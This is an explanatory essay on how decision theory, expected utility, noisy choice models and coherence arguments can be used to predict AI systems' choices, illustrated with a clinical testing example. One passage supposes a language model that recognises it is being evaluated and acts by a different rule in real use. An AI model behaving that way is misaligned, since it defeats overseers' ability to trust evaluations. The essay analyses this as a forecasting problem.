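# Using decision theory to predict how AI systems will act

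## How decision theory turns preferences and beliefs into predictions

Decision theory is the formal study of choice. It describes an agent by its preferences, its beliefs, and a decision rule, which is the procedure for turning those preferences and beliefs into a choice. Philosophers and economists developed the theory with people in mind. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, traces how AI research adopted it from economics as a model of what a rational machine would do. The theory also offers a way to forecast an AI system's behaviour in situations where nobody has yet observed it. If the preferences and beliefs that explain a system's choices in one situation also hold in another, an observer can calculate the new choices in advance. Whether they do hold for systems that learned their behaviour from data is a contested empirical question.

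### Two kinds of mistake and a threshold

Take a system that reads patients' records and decides whom to send for a kidney-disease test. It can miss a sick patient (a false negative) or send a healthy one (a false positive, or false alarm). Suppose it treats a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, so that the costs are $c_{FN} = 2$ and $c_{FP} = 1$, and a correct decision costs nothing. For a patient who has the disease with probability $p$, testing has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times c_{FP}$, because it is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Not testing has an expected cost of $p \times c_{FN}$. Testing is therefore the cheaper choice when $p \times c_{FN} > (1-p) \times c_{FP}$, which rearranges to

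$$\text{test when } p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

Suppose testing a healthy patient has a loss of 1 and failing to test a sick one has a loss of 2. The system then tests when the probability of illness is above one third. For a patient at 40%, the expected loss is 0.6 with testing and 0.8 without, so the system tests. At 20%, the expected losses are 0.8 and 0.4, so it does not.

Doctors have had this threshold rule for almost fifty years, from a paper by Pauker and Kassirer. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) writes the threshold as $1/(r+1)$, where $r$ is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. Each loss is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same patient, so the loss from a miss excludes the price of the test, which the clinic pays for sick and healthy patients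 alike. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a practice problem in which a miss has a loss of 80 and the probability is 0.30. The problem has no answer without a figure for a false alarm, because the rule needs both losses. If a false alarm has a loss of 20, the expected loss is 0.70 × 20 = 14 for acting and 0.30 × 80 = 24 for holding back, so the answer is to act.

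An observer can also use the rule to infer a system's preferences from its decisions. If she knows each patient's probability of disease and sees that the system tests nearly everyone above one third and hardly anyone below, she can infer that it treats a miss as about twice as bad as a false alarm. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) formalises this inference as inverse decision theory. The method recovers only the ratio of the two penalties, since penalties of 10 and 20 give the same threshold as 1 and 2, but the ratio is enough to predict which patients the system will test.

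Suppose the same system is used in a second clinic, where five patients have probabilities of 10%, 25%, 35%, 50% and 80%. Using the fitted costs, we can predict that it will test the last three. We can also predict what it will do if the second clinic has a gentler test that halves the cost of a false alarm, which we could not do from a record of past behaviour alone. The threshold drops to 0.5/2.5, or 20%, so the system should also test the patient at 25%.

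That prediction depends on two assumptions. The first is that the system's beliefs match the probabilities the observer used. A system that weighs both mistakes equally, but believes the risk is 50% whenever it is really 33%, would have behaved the same way in the first clinic. If its beliefs are accurate in the second clinic, it will switch at a risk of 50% there.

The other assumption is that the system weighs harms the same way in a new setting. Among human doctors, these weights vary a great deal with who is asked and how. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* reports interviews with 242 physicians about suspected tuberculosis that the usual microscope test had not confirmed. Asked to weigh the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated against the harm of treating a healthy one, they gave median ratios of 8 in India, 2 in Pakistan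 and 1.4 in Bangladesh. Those ratios imply treating when the probability of tuberculosis is above about 11%, 33% and 42%, respectively. The method of measurement mattered as much as the country. Across all three countries, the intuitive ratio was 3, for a threshold of 25%, while a ratio calculated from published data was 16, for a threshold of 5.9%. The doctors gave their intuitive weights in interviews, and their treatment decisions might imply different ones.

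### Preference, belief and utility

In *Decision Theory*, Thoma says that an agent weakly prefers one option to another if it finds the first at least as choiceworthy, or if it is disposed to choose the first when both are available. The second sense is more useful for predicting AI systems, because an observer can record choices. A belief, in this theory, is a probability that the agent assigns to a state of the world, such as "this patient has kidney disease".

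A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The costs in the clinic are utilities with the sign reversed:

| | Patient has the disease | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 | −1 |
| Do not test | −2 | 0 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by the probabilities of the columns:

$$EU(A) = \sum_j p(S_j)\, u(O_j)$$

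where $S_j$ is a state of the world and $O_j$ is the outcome of option $A$ in that state. An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the highest such average.

In 1654 Pascal and Fermat valued a gamble at its average payout in money. By that measure, staking your last dollar on an even chance of getting two back is a fair bet, even if you cannot eat if you lose. Daniel Bernoulli addressed this problem in 1738 by averaging utility, the satisfaction that money brings, to which each extra dollar adds less as a person gets richer. He left open how to measure utility. Few people could report their own utilities by introspection, and an AI system's report might be no more reliable.

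### What the representation theorems establish

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a known probability for each. If an agent's preferences meet four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value the agent maximises. *VNM Theorem*, by abramdemski, reduces this to the slogan that the rational choice is the one with the best average case.

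Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, so no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Independence, the condition that makes averaging work, requires that an agent that prefers A to B also prefers "A with probability $q$, otherwise C" to "B with probability $q$, otherwise C", for any C. If the clinic's system would rather raise a false alarm than miss a case, it should keep that preference when both options come with the same 50% chance that the power fails and nothing happens.

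The proof also gives a way to measure utilities. We assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then find the mixture of the two that the agent considers exactly as good as the outcome in between. The probability of the best outcome in that mixture is the utility of the outcome in between. In the clinic, a correct decision gets 1 and a miss gets 0. If the system is indifferent between a false alarm for sure and a coin flip between a correct decision and a miss, the false alarm gets 0.5. A miss is then worse than a correct decision by 1, and a false alarm is worse by 0.5. This is the same two-to-one ratio as before, but obtained from choices between lotteries, without any patients. The ratios between utility differences determine the threshold, and they stay the same whichever zero point and unit we choose for the scale.

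Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. He showed that if an agent's preferences between acts with uncertain outcomes meet certain conditions, those preferences alone determine both a utility function and a single probability function. Buchak's *Decision Theory* recounts that Frank Ramsey had found the basic method in 1926. Suppose a system wants a prize, and would rather receive it if a patient has a disease than hold a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of winning it, but would prefer a ticket with a 40% chance to either. We can infer, without asking the system, that it puts the probability of disease between 30% and 40%. Savage's proof requires strong assumptions, such as that for every outcome there is an act that brings it about in every state of the world, and that the agent has preferences over all such acts. An observer of a real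 system sees only a small sample of its choices and has to infer its other preferences.

Neither theorem shows that any person or machine meets the conditions. Showing that requires evidence or a separate argument such as the money pump, in which an agent with circular preferences pays for a series of trades and ends up with what it had at the start, less the money it paid. The theorems also don't restrict what an agent wants, so a system that preferred missing cases to finding them could satisfy every condition. Nor do they show whether the derived numbers match anything inside the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges that an agent could satisfy Savage's conditions while its actual beliefs and desires were quite different from the derived ones, though it regards the expected utility reading as the best explanation of such orderly choices.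 A finite record of choices also usually fits many utility functions.

The worst difficulty for prediction is deciding what counts as a distinct outcome. Buchak retells John Broome's story of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home to Rome because Rome bores him, and mountaineering to home because staying home from the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences are circular. The circle disappears if "home, having turned down the mountains" and "home, having turned down Rome" count as different outcomes, which seems reasonable in Maurice's case. But if outcomes are split finely enough, any behaviour can be described as expected utility maximisation, so the theory predicts nothing. As Buchak points out, knowing a preference in one context then tells us nothing about preferences in a slightly different one.

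Experimenters who work with AI systems have to close this loophole by assumption. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, let utility depend on the action and the true state but not on the individual case. In the clinic, this means that a missed case must be equally bad for every patient. Without such a restriction, the observer could explain each decision by inventing utilities for that patient, which would not help predict the decision for the next one.

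### Advising, explaining and predicting

People use decision theory to advise, explain and predict, and evidence against one use doesn't necessarily count against the others. An adviser uses it to tell a clinic to test patients whose chance of illness is above one third, given how bad the clinic considers each kind of mistake. Someone explaining a system's past decisions uses it to infer what the system wanted, for example that it tested a patient with a 40% chance of illness because it considers a missed case twice as bad as an unnecessary test. A forecaster uses it only to predict whether the system will test the next patient.

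Suppose the system has a quirk and tests almost everyone over seventy, whatever the risk. The advice still holds, because it never depended on what the system does. The explanation may also hold if we follow Buchak's suggestion to interpret an imperfect agent through the nearest consistent set of preferences and count the remaining choices as lapses. But a forecaster can't set the quirk aside as a lapse, because a model that leaves it out will be wrong about almost every healthy seventy-five-year-old. In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica complains that critics who object that people are not rational confuse the theory as a benchmark with the theory as a description. That is a good defence of the benchmark, but it doesn't help anyone use decision theory to predict AI systems, because the systems'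 regular departures from the ideal are part of what has to be predicted.

### Computing expected utility and acting as if

None of this requires the system to perform the calculation. In the clinic, one system might estimate the probability, multiply it by the costs and compare the totals, while another might apply a built-in cutoff of one third without representing costs at all. Given the same patients and the same risk estimates, both would make the same decisions and act as if they minimised expected cost.

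Economists have long been content to say that agents act as if they maximise utility. Philosophers disagree about what utilities are. Realists, in Thoma's terms, hold that they measure something psychological, such as strength of desire, while constructivists treat them as a convenient summary of preferences. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, adopt a third position, quoted from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Modelling a system as a utility maximiser can work even when nobody thinks the system deliberates. Naudé cites a 2021 study by Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, who modelled 200 image-classifying networks as utility maximisers that give up some utility to learn, and predicted their classification performance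 with more than 94% accuracy.

Still, a forecaster can't ignore the mechanism altogether. When the gentler test arrives and a false alarm does half as much harm, the system that calculates lowers its threshold to 20%, while the one with the fixed cutoff stays at one third. A claim that a system acts as if it maximised expected utility therefore needs to state the range of conditions it covers, including which patients and how harmful each kind of error is. The mechanism determines how far that range extends, and for most AI systems nobody knows the mechanism in enough detail to say.

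### Noisy choices

Real choices do not flip cleanly at a threshold. The same person, or the same AI system, facing the same patient twice may decide differently. A random utility model handles this by adding noise to each option's utility and supposing that the agent picks whichever total is highest. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option $i$ is

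$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $u_i$ is the utility of option $i$, the sum in the denominator runs over all the options, and $\tau$ sets the amount of noise. This is the logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s.

For the patient at 40%, testing has an expected utility of −0.6 and not testing −0.8. With two options only the difference matters, and the formula reduces to $1/(1 + e^{-0.2/\tau})$. With little noise, at $\tau = 0.1$, the system tests such patients 88% of the time. With $\tau = 1$ it tests them 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. Other patients look like this:

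| Probability of disease | Advantage of testing | Share tested, τ = 0.1 | Share tested, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.4 | 2% | 40% |
| 33.3% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 88% | 55% |
| 70% | 1.1 | over 99.9% | 75% |

Both columns cross one half at the same threshold, so an observer with enough data can recover the costs from a noisy system as well as from a less noisy one. But she can't separate the size of the utilities from the amount of noise. Doubling every utility and doubling $\tau$ leaves each entry unchanged, so she can't tell a weak preference with little noise from a strong preference with proportionally more noise.

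The exact shape of the curve is a convenient assumption, and much of the theory holds without it. Yamin and colleagues allow for a much wider class of near-rational agents, which includes the logit model as a special case. For a decision like the clinic's, agents in this wider class must still meet two conditions. The probability of testing should never fall as the believed probability of disease rises. And once the observer knows what the system believes about a patient, its decision should give her no further information about whether that patient is sick. If it does, the system had information that its stated belief left out. Choices can violate either condition, and an observer who later learns which patients were sick can check both without knowing the costs.

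### How a language model comes to choose

Researchers have mostly applied these ideas to language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous quantity of text. Further training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody writes a utility function into the model at any point. The score guides training, but it doesn't follow that the finished system pursues anything like it.

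Given a prompt, a language model calculates a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this conversion is the logit formula. The raw scores take the place of utilities, and $\tau$ is the setting engineers call temperature. Near zero temperature, the model always picks its top-scoring token, and at very high temperature it picks tokens almost at random. If the prompt asks for only A or B, researchers can read the "utilities" of the two answers directly from the scores, which economists have never been able to do with a person. If a company keeps the scores private, researchers can instead ask the question many times and count the answers.

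This exact match doesn't show that a model has preferences. It holds for any model, however inconsistent, because it holds separately for each prompt. The scores could favour A in one prompt and B in a trivially reworded one, and the formula would fit both. The scores express a preference only if they depend on what the options offer and not on how the prompt presents them. When Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models a choice of investments, the models reliably rejected plainly worse options, but moving an option to another place in the list could change its score, and so could adding a third option that nobody should want. Lowering the temperature makes a model's choices more consistent when the same prompt is repeated, but not across different prompts.

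Ordinary use also differs from the one-token experiment because current models often write pages of reasoning before they answer. Each token of that reasoning is a random draw, so the final choice depends on a long chain of draws. The random utility model can still describe how often each answer comes up, but its $\tau$ no longer equals the temperature setting, and the observer has to estimate it from repeated runs.

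### How far a prediction has to travel

Any model of choice can be made to fit the choices it was built on. The usual check is held-out prediction, which means predicting choices that the observer didn't use to fit the model. Success is stronger evidence for the model when the held-out choices differ more from those used for fitting. Transfer, which means predicting successfully in a different kind of situation, is a harder test and a matter of degree.

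| What is new | In the clinic | What has to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The items, in the same format | Patients whom the observer has not seen, with the same question | The cost ratio, and a way to tell what the system believes about each patient |
| The wording or the payoffs of the same decision | The costs restated as a bet, or a cheaper test | A steady link from the payoffs in the prompt to the choice |
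| The kind of task | Sharing twenty test slots among a hundred patients, or drafting the clinic's screening policy | Preferences that do not depend on the question that brought them out |
| The environment, with real consequences | The system books the tests, and patients turn up | Those same preferences, whether or not anything hangs on the choice |

The system with the fixed cutoff would pass an evaluation on any number of new patients but fail the first time the price of a medical test changed. High accuracy on new items is therefore weak evidence about anything lower in the table.

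Smolin and Wilder designed their study to cover new wording and new payoffs. They gave a model the same choice as a probability cutoff, as a pair of costs, and as a bet that gains $r$ points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. When $r$ is 2, 4, 9 and 19, all three versions imply thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%, so any difference between the answers comes from the wording. They also fitted their account of the model's choices on two of three subjects (kidney screening, a party game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments) and tested it on the third. These subjects differ greatly, but in each one the model still makes a single choice about one unknown fact, and Smolin and Wilder leave other kinds of tasks to future work.

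The step to real consequences differs from the other steps because the system may notice it. Choices between described outcomes that change nothing for the system are stated preferences, while revealed preferences are inferred from choices the system has to act on. Economists distrust people's stated preferences because people can claim to value anything when the claim has no consequences for them. Language models add another complication, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could give consistent, predictable answers about every hypothetical patient and still book real patients by a different rule.

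## The argument that capable AI systems will maximise expected utility

The representation theorems leave open whether any AI system will meet their conditions. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave a reason to expect that advanced systems will. He argued that a system whose preferences do not fit a utility function has "vulnerabilities", meaning ways to lose resources and get nothing for them, and that a self-improving system would be driven to turn its goals into a utility function. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, built up the same idea from everyday examples. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

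1. If an agent violates any of the axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards, with nothing gained in return.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not accept such trades, because the losses would get in the way of whatever the systems are doing.
3. Highly capable AI systems will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximised expected utility.

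If the argument worked, it would tell us something about future AI systems without our knowing how developers will build them or what goals they will have. A forecaster also needs the premise that knowing a system maximises expected utility narrows down what it will do.

### Money pumps

Suppose a software agent rents servers for a company. It prefers data centre B to A, C to B, and A to C, and it will always pay €1 to move to a centre it prefers. It starts in A with €100, and a broker makes it three offers:

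| Offer | The agent gives up | The agent receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A | €100 |
| First | A and €1 | B | €99 |
| Second | B and €1 | C | €98 |
| Third | C and €1 | A | €97 |

The agent now has A again but is three euros poorer, although in every trade it preferred what it got to what it gave up. The broker can repeat the offers, and after 33 rounds the agent has €1 left. No utility function fits these preferences, since A would need a higher number than C, C a higher number than B, and B a higher number than A. If the agent had refused every offer, it would have kept A and its money. Decision theorists call its behaviour a dominated strategy, because another available strategy would have done better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

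A money pump can work without a dishonest broker. Yudkowsky borrows Omohundro's example of a person who prefers being in Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time taking taxis around the same three cities.

Similar reasoning applies to how much an agent wants things. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing, however much she likes oranges. To be safe from such losses, she has to trade in a way that is consistent with some fixed set of relative values, and those relative values are utilities.

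The agent need not know its own rates. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved two more lives and spent $900,000 less. An administrator who makes every such improvement will act as if he put a single price on a life, except when an option is too large for his budget, even if he would be horrified to name that price.

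The argument also has a version for beliefs, called a Dutch book. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if the coin lands heads, and 70 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if it lands tails. The two tickets cost €1.30 together and only one of them can pay out, so the agent loses 30 cents however the coin lands.

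Violating independence can also lose an agent money. Take an agent that prefers A to B, but prefers a coin flip between B and C to one between A and C. It holds a flip that gives A on heads and C on tails, and pays €1 to replace A with B. If the coin lands tails, it gets the C it would have had anyway and is €1 poorer. If the coin lands heads, it gets B and pays another €1 to swap B for A, so it ends up with the A it would have had anyway and is €2 poorer.

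All these agents are short-sighted. If the server agent knew about all three offers in advance, and knew that a refusal would end the offers, it could reason backwards. Once in C, it would pay to return to A, so accepting the second offer would leave it in A with €97. It prefers to stay in B with €99, so it would accept the first offer, refuse the second, and avoid the pump despite its circular preferences. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that also work on agents with foresight, but these require further assumptions about how such agents choose.

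Nobody has found a money pump that exploits violations of continuity, the axiom that rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them is small enough to accept. Consider a medical system that treats a patient's death as infinitely worse than any expense. It will pay €1 to remove a 10% risk of death, and also to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The second payment may be a poor use of money, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because the system gets the reduction in risk that it paid for. The system would not necessarily be easy to swindle either. If someone offered to prevent infinite suffering for €100, it would still have to consider whether he was lying and whether the money could do more elsewhere.

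The first premise is therefore unsupported as stated. The lack of support for continuity matters little for prediction. A forecaster can assume continuity to keep her model simple, just as she assumes a particular shape for the noise in a system's choices. She can also use a formal model that doesn't require it, although such models rule out less behaviour. Completeness is a much more serious problem, but it matters only if capable systems would avoid exploitation.

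### Would capable systems avoid exploitation?

There are good reasons to expect AI systems to move somewhat towards maximising expected utility. Developers work hard to make their systems competent, customers abandon the less competent ones, and AI systems increasingly help to train their successors. Similarly, natural selection tends to remove an animal's habit once other animals start to exploit it. An AI system that could redesign itself might even remove weaknesses before anyone had exploited them.

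But competition has not made every successful decision-maker consistent. Suppose three company directors vote on plans X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Its preferences are circular even though each director's are consistent. Yet boards that decide by majority vote do well enough in highly competitive markets. Presumably others rarely exploit such circular preferences to take a company's money, or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the losses.

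Greater intelligence does not guarantee consistency. Humans violate the axioms in many ways, while many other animals come close to satisfying them. One possible reason is that an agent with a more detailed picture of the world can have preferences about more things, and so has more preferences to keep consistent.

Being immune to money pumps benefits an agent only if someone is able and willing to run one. The broker has to discover the server agent's circular preferences, want to profit from them, and have access to all three data centres. This combination may be rare. But AI systems could be easier to exploit than people, because a customer can map a commercial model's preferences by asking copies of it thousands of questions.

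Even then, immunity to money pumps offers little protection against other kinds of exploitation. Fraudsters usually succeed by giving people false information, and skilled traders profit by knowing more than the other side. The server agent could satisfy every axiom and still pay a forged invoice. A developer with limited time might do better to train it to recognise forgeries than to remove the last inconsistency from its preferences.

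Consistency also takes computing power. An agent that keeps track of fifty yes-or-no facts has more than a quadrillion possible states of the world to consider. It can group states together to reduce the work, but then it ignores differences that may matter. A practical system could not work out the best choice in every situation at that level of detail, although it might approximate that choice in the situations it meets most often.

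An AI system that trains its own successor may even have a reason to pass on an inconsistency in its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A, which its maker would see as paying for something worse.

Yudkowsky's own claim is more cautious than the three-step argument. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* he grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but suggests that humans may be unable to spot a powerful machine's remaining mistakes. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, limits the prediction to violations of coherence simple enough for humans to foresee. Strong and general optimisation should remove those, so we should not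 expect to be able to name in advance a situation in which the system will be incoherent. The prediction would not cover a system that became powerful by running a fixed set of algorithms on far more hardware, without any general pressure to remove waste.

This weaker claim avoids most of the objections above, but it is less useful to a forecaster. A chess novice cannot predict where a grandmaster will blunder, but cannot predict the grandmaster's next move either. Even if we know that we will not catch a system in a mistake, we also need to know its preferences and beliefs to predict what it will choose.

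AI Impacts' *Agency* reaches a similarly modest conclusion, that there is "probably a pressure to become more coherent" for anything that has preferences. The pressure should be strongest where inconsistency leads to losses and the system gets feedback about them. An agent that deals with brokers all day may become very hard to money-pump on server prices. We can infer little from that about how consistently it will weigh an employee's privacy against a deadline if nobody has corrected its choices there. Experimenters can test today's language models directly for preference cycles, without assuming that competition has removed such cycles.

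Even perfect coherence would limit behaviour very little by itself. As with Maurice's holidays, an observer who splits outcomes finely enough can make the server agent's circular trades look consistent. To rule out that interpretation, she needs evidence about the system's goals, for example from how its developers trained it. The exploitation argument provides no such evidence, because it was meant to work whatever the system's goals are.

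### Options that the agent does not rank

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent, so the fact that it will choose something when it has to does not show that its preferences are complete.

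An AI system can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose a system helps a charity choose projects, and has no preference between a village clinic (A) and a library (B). We add €1,000 to the clinic's budget and call the improved option A+. If the system was indifferent between A and B, it should prefer A+ to B. But it may still have no preference between A+ and B, because €1,000 is too little to settle how a clinic compares with a library. In that case, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

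No utility function can represent this gap. If the system treated A and B as equally good, and likewise A+ and B, all three would need the same utility, even though the system prefers A+ to A.

The corresponding money pump takes two trades. The system starts with A+, and someone offers it B in exchange. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. Someone then offers it A in exchange for B, and again it may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with A when it could have kept A+, so it has lost €1,000 from the clinic's budget for nothing.

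However, the system's preferences don't require it to make both trades. Thornley proposes a rule under which it never chooses an option that it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Once the system has traded A+ for B, it refuses to trade B for A, because A is worse than the A+ it gave up. It keeps B, and since it has no preference between B and A+, it has not suffered a loss by its own standards.

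The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if, as the proof assumes, the agent can foresee the offers and its own later choices, and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent has to take Z. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then Z is also worse than X, and an agent that knew it would be left with Y and Z would not have turned down X.

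A simpler rule would be to trade only for something strictly better. This also stops the agent from trading A+ for A, but it can make the agent miss a gain. If the agent starts with A and can reach A+ only by trading through B, it will refuse the first trade and keep A.

Thornley also claims that the theorems usually cited for the exploitation argument do not establish it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems are about agents that satisfy certain axioms, and neither theorem involves exploitation. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky also mentions, does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Published money pumps for the other axioms generally assume completeness, so a system with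 preferential gaps could escape those too.

Some readers of *There are no coherence theorems* rejected its title. One offered a small theorem about an agent that has a price for moving between any two situations. If no series of moves can return the agent to its starting point at a net cost, its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that avoiding circular preferences falls well short of maximising expected utility. The commenter acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. Another commenter wanted a more compelling case against completeness and against other possible exploitation arguments. That would matter if Thornley were claiming that advanced systems will have incomplete preferences, but he needs only to show that they can avoid exploitation without having complete ones.

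A more substantial objection from defenders of completeness is that Thornley's rule makes choices depend on history. If two copies of the charity's system both hold B and are offered A, the copy that gave up A+ refuses, while the copy that started with B may accept. They act differently despite having the same preferences and options. On one view of rationality, a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. Philosophers who take this view can construct a stronger money pump, in which an agent with incomplete preferences has to accept a loss.

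Thornley replies that showing what rationality requires does not show how AI systems will act. The exploitation argument works only if advanced systems ignore their past choices, and there is no obvious reason why they would. The rule protects them from loss and never requires them to act against a preference. It is also technically easy to follow, since many software agents already keep a record of their earlier steps, often in the prompt.

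A utility function can fit all of a system's past choices and still mispredict its next one. Once the system has exchanged A+ for B and refused A, its choices match those of an agent that ranks B first, A+ second and A third, so a defender of expected utility could say that its preferences look complete. But if the charity then starts a new copy of the system with B and offers it A, a utility function fitted to the earlier choices predicts a refusal, while a system with a preferential gap may accept. To predict the choice, the forecaster needs to know which options the system has turned down and which pairs it does not rank.

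### The comparison with an ideal heat engine

Some researchers who accept that real systems will never be perfectly coherent still defend the ideal as a guide to understanding them. They compare an ideal reasoner to the Carnot engine, a perfectly efficient heat engine that the French engineer Sadi Carnot described in 1824. Nobody can build one, but no real engine that works between the same two temperatures can be more efficient. For an engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin, the limit is

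$$1 - \frac{300}{600} = 50\%$$

Engineers can compare a real engine with this limit to see how much energy it wastes. By analogy, an AI system that loses money in a circle of trades is wasting resources, and more advanced systems should come closer to the ideal.

The analogy is open to doubt because an ideal of reasoning as precise as Carnot's may not exist. Even if it does, researchers would have to discover it, understand it in depth, and apply it to machine learning before developers built powerful AI by other means. They are less likely to manage this if they have less time. Developers built today's most capable systems by training large neural networks, which nobody derived from a complete theory of ideal reasoning.

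Probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they cause, help to explain how researchers built game-playing systems such as DeepMind's AlphaZero. More recent work on idealised agents has been less relevant to such systems. An example is logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Defenders of this work can reasonably answer that the newer theories may take time to become useful, as the older ones did.

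A sceptic can also accept much of the exploitation argument. Advanced systems may well be harder to exploit than today's, and some utility function may describe their choices. That function need not be simple, though, and the system need not calculate expected utilities before it acts. Suppose someone tells a powerful system to make paperclips. If its utility were the number of paperclips at the end of history, we could predict some extreme behaviour. But a trained system might respond to the instruction in a way that only a very complicated utility function could describe, and an observer might be unable to work out that function from the system's past choices.

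The engine comparison also makes the forecaster's task look easier than it is. An engineer can calculate the Carnot limit of 50% from two thermometer readings, though she has to measure a particular engine's friction and heat losses to learn whether it will reach 20% or 40%. A forecaster has to estimate an AI system's utilities and beliefs just to work out its ideal choice, and then has to estimate how far the system will depart from it.

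## Why behaviour alone does not fix a system's goals

Watching what an AI system does is not enough to establish what it wants. Splitting outcomes finely enough made even Maurice's circular preferences look consistent, and a version of that method works for any behaviour, including behaviour with no goal behind it.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

Take a robot whose arm jerks once a second because of the way an engineer wired it. Let a history be the complete record of everything the robot has sensed and done. We can define a utility function over histories:

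$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the wiring produces} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A utility function can assign 1 to whatever a robot actually does and 0 to anything else. The robot then always gets the highest possible score, so it maximises expected utility. The same method works for a chess program or a chatbot, so a system can satisfy every coherence axiom without trying to bring anything about. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits this point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who concludes that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour.

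A utility function that gives a 1 to whatever history the robot's wiring produces is useless for prediction. We can't use it to predict whether the robot will still twitch under water, because we must already know what the wiring does there to know which underwater histories have a utility of 1. A second robot might twitch just as often but be trying to twitch as much as possible. When its battery runs low, we would expect it to look for a charger, because it can't twitch without power. The first robot will simply stop, and its utility function gives a 1 to the history in which it stops.

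Expected utility theory rules out more behaviour if utility can depend only on the state of the world and not on how that state came about. If the server agent values money and pays three euros to end up in the data centre where it started, it can't be maximising a utility function of this kind. But this restriction also excludes reasonable preferences. A clinic may care whether a patient agreed to a test beforehand, even though the final state could be the same either way.

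Defenders of the exploitation argument reply that training will remove strange preferences over histories. Developers mostly reward systems for results, so a system that wastes effort going in circles will score badly. This is a good reason to expect advanced systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on how developers train AI, so a forecaster has to check it against the training of the system she is studying.

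### Inferring rewards from behaviour

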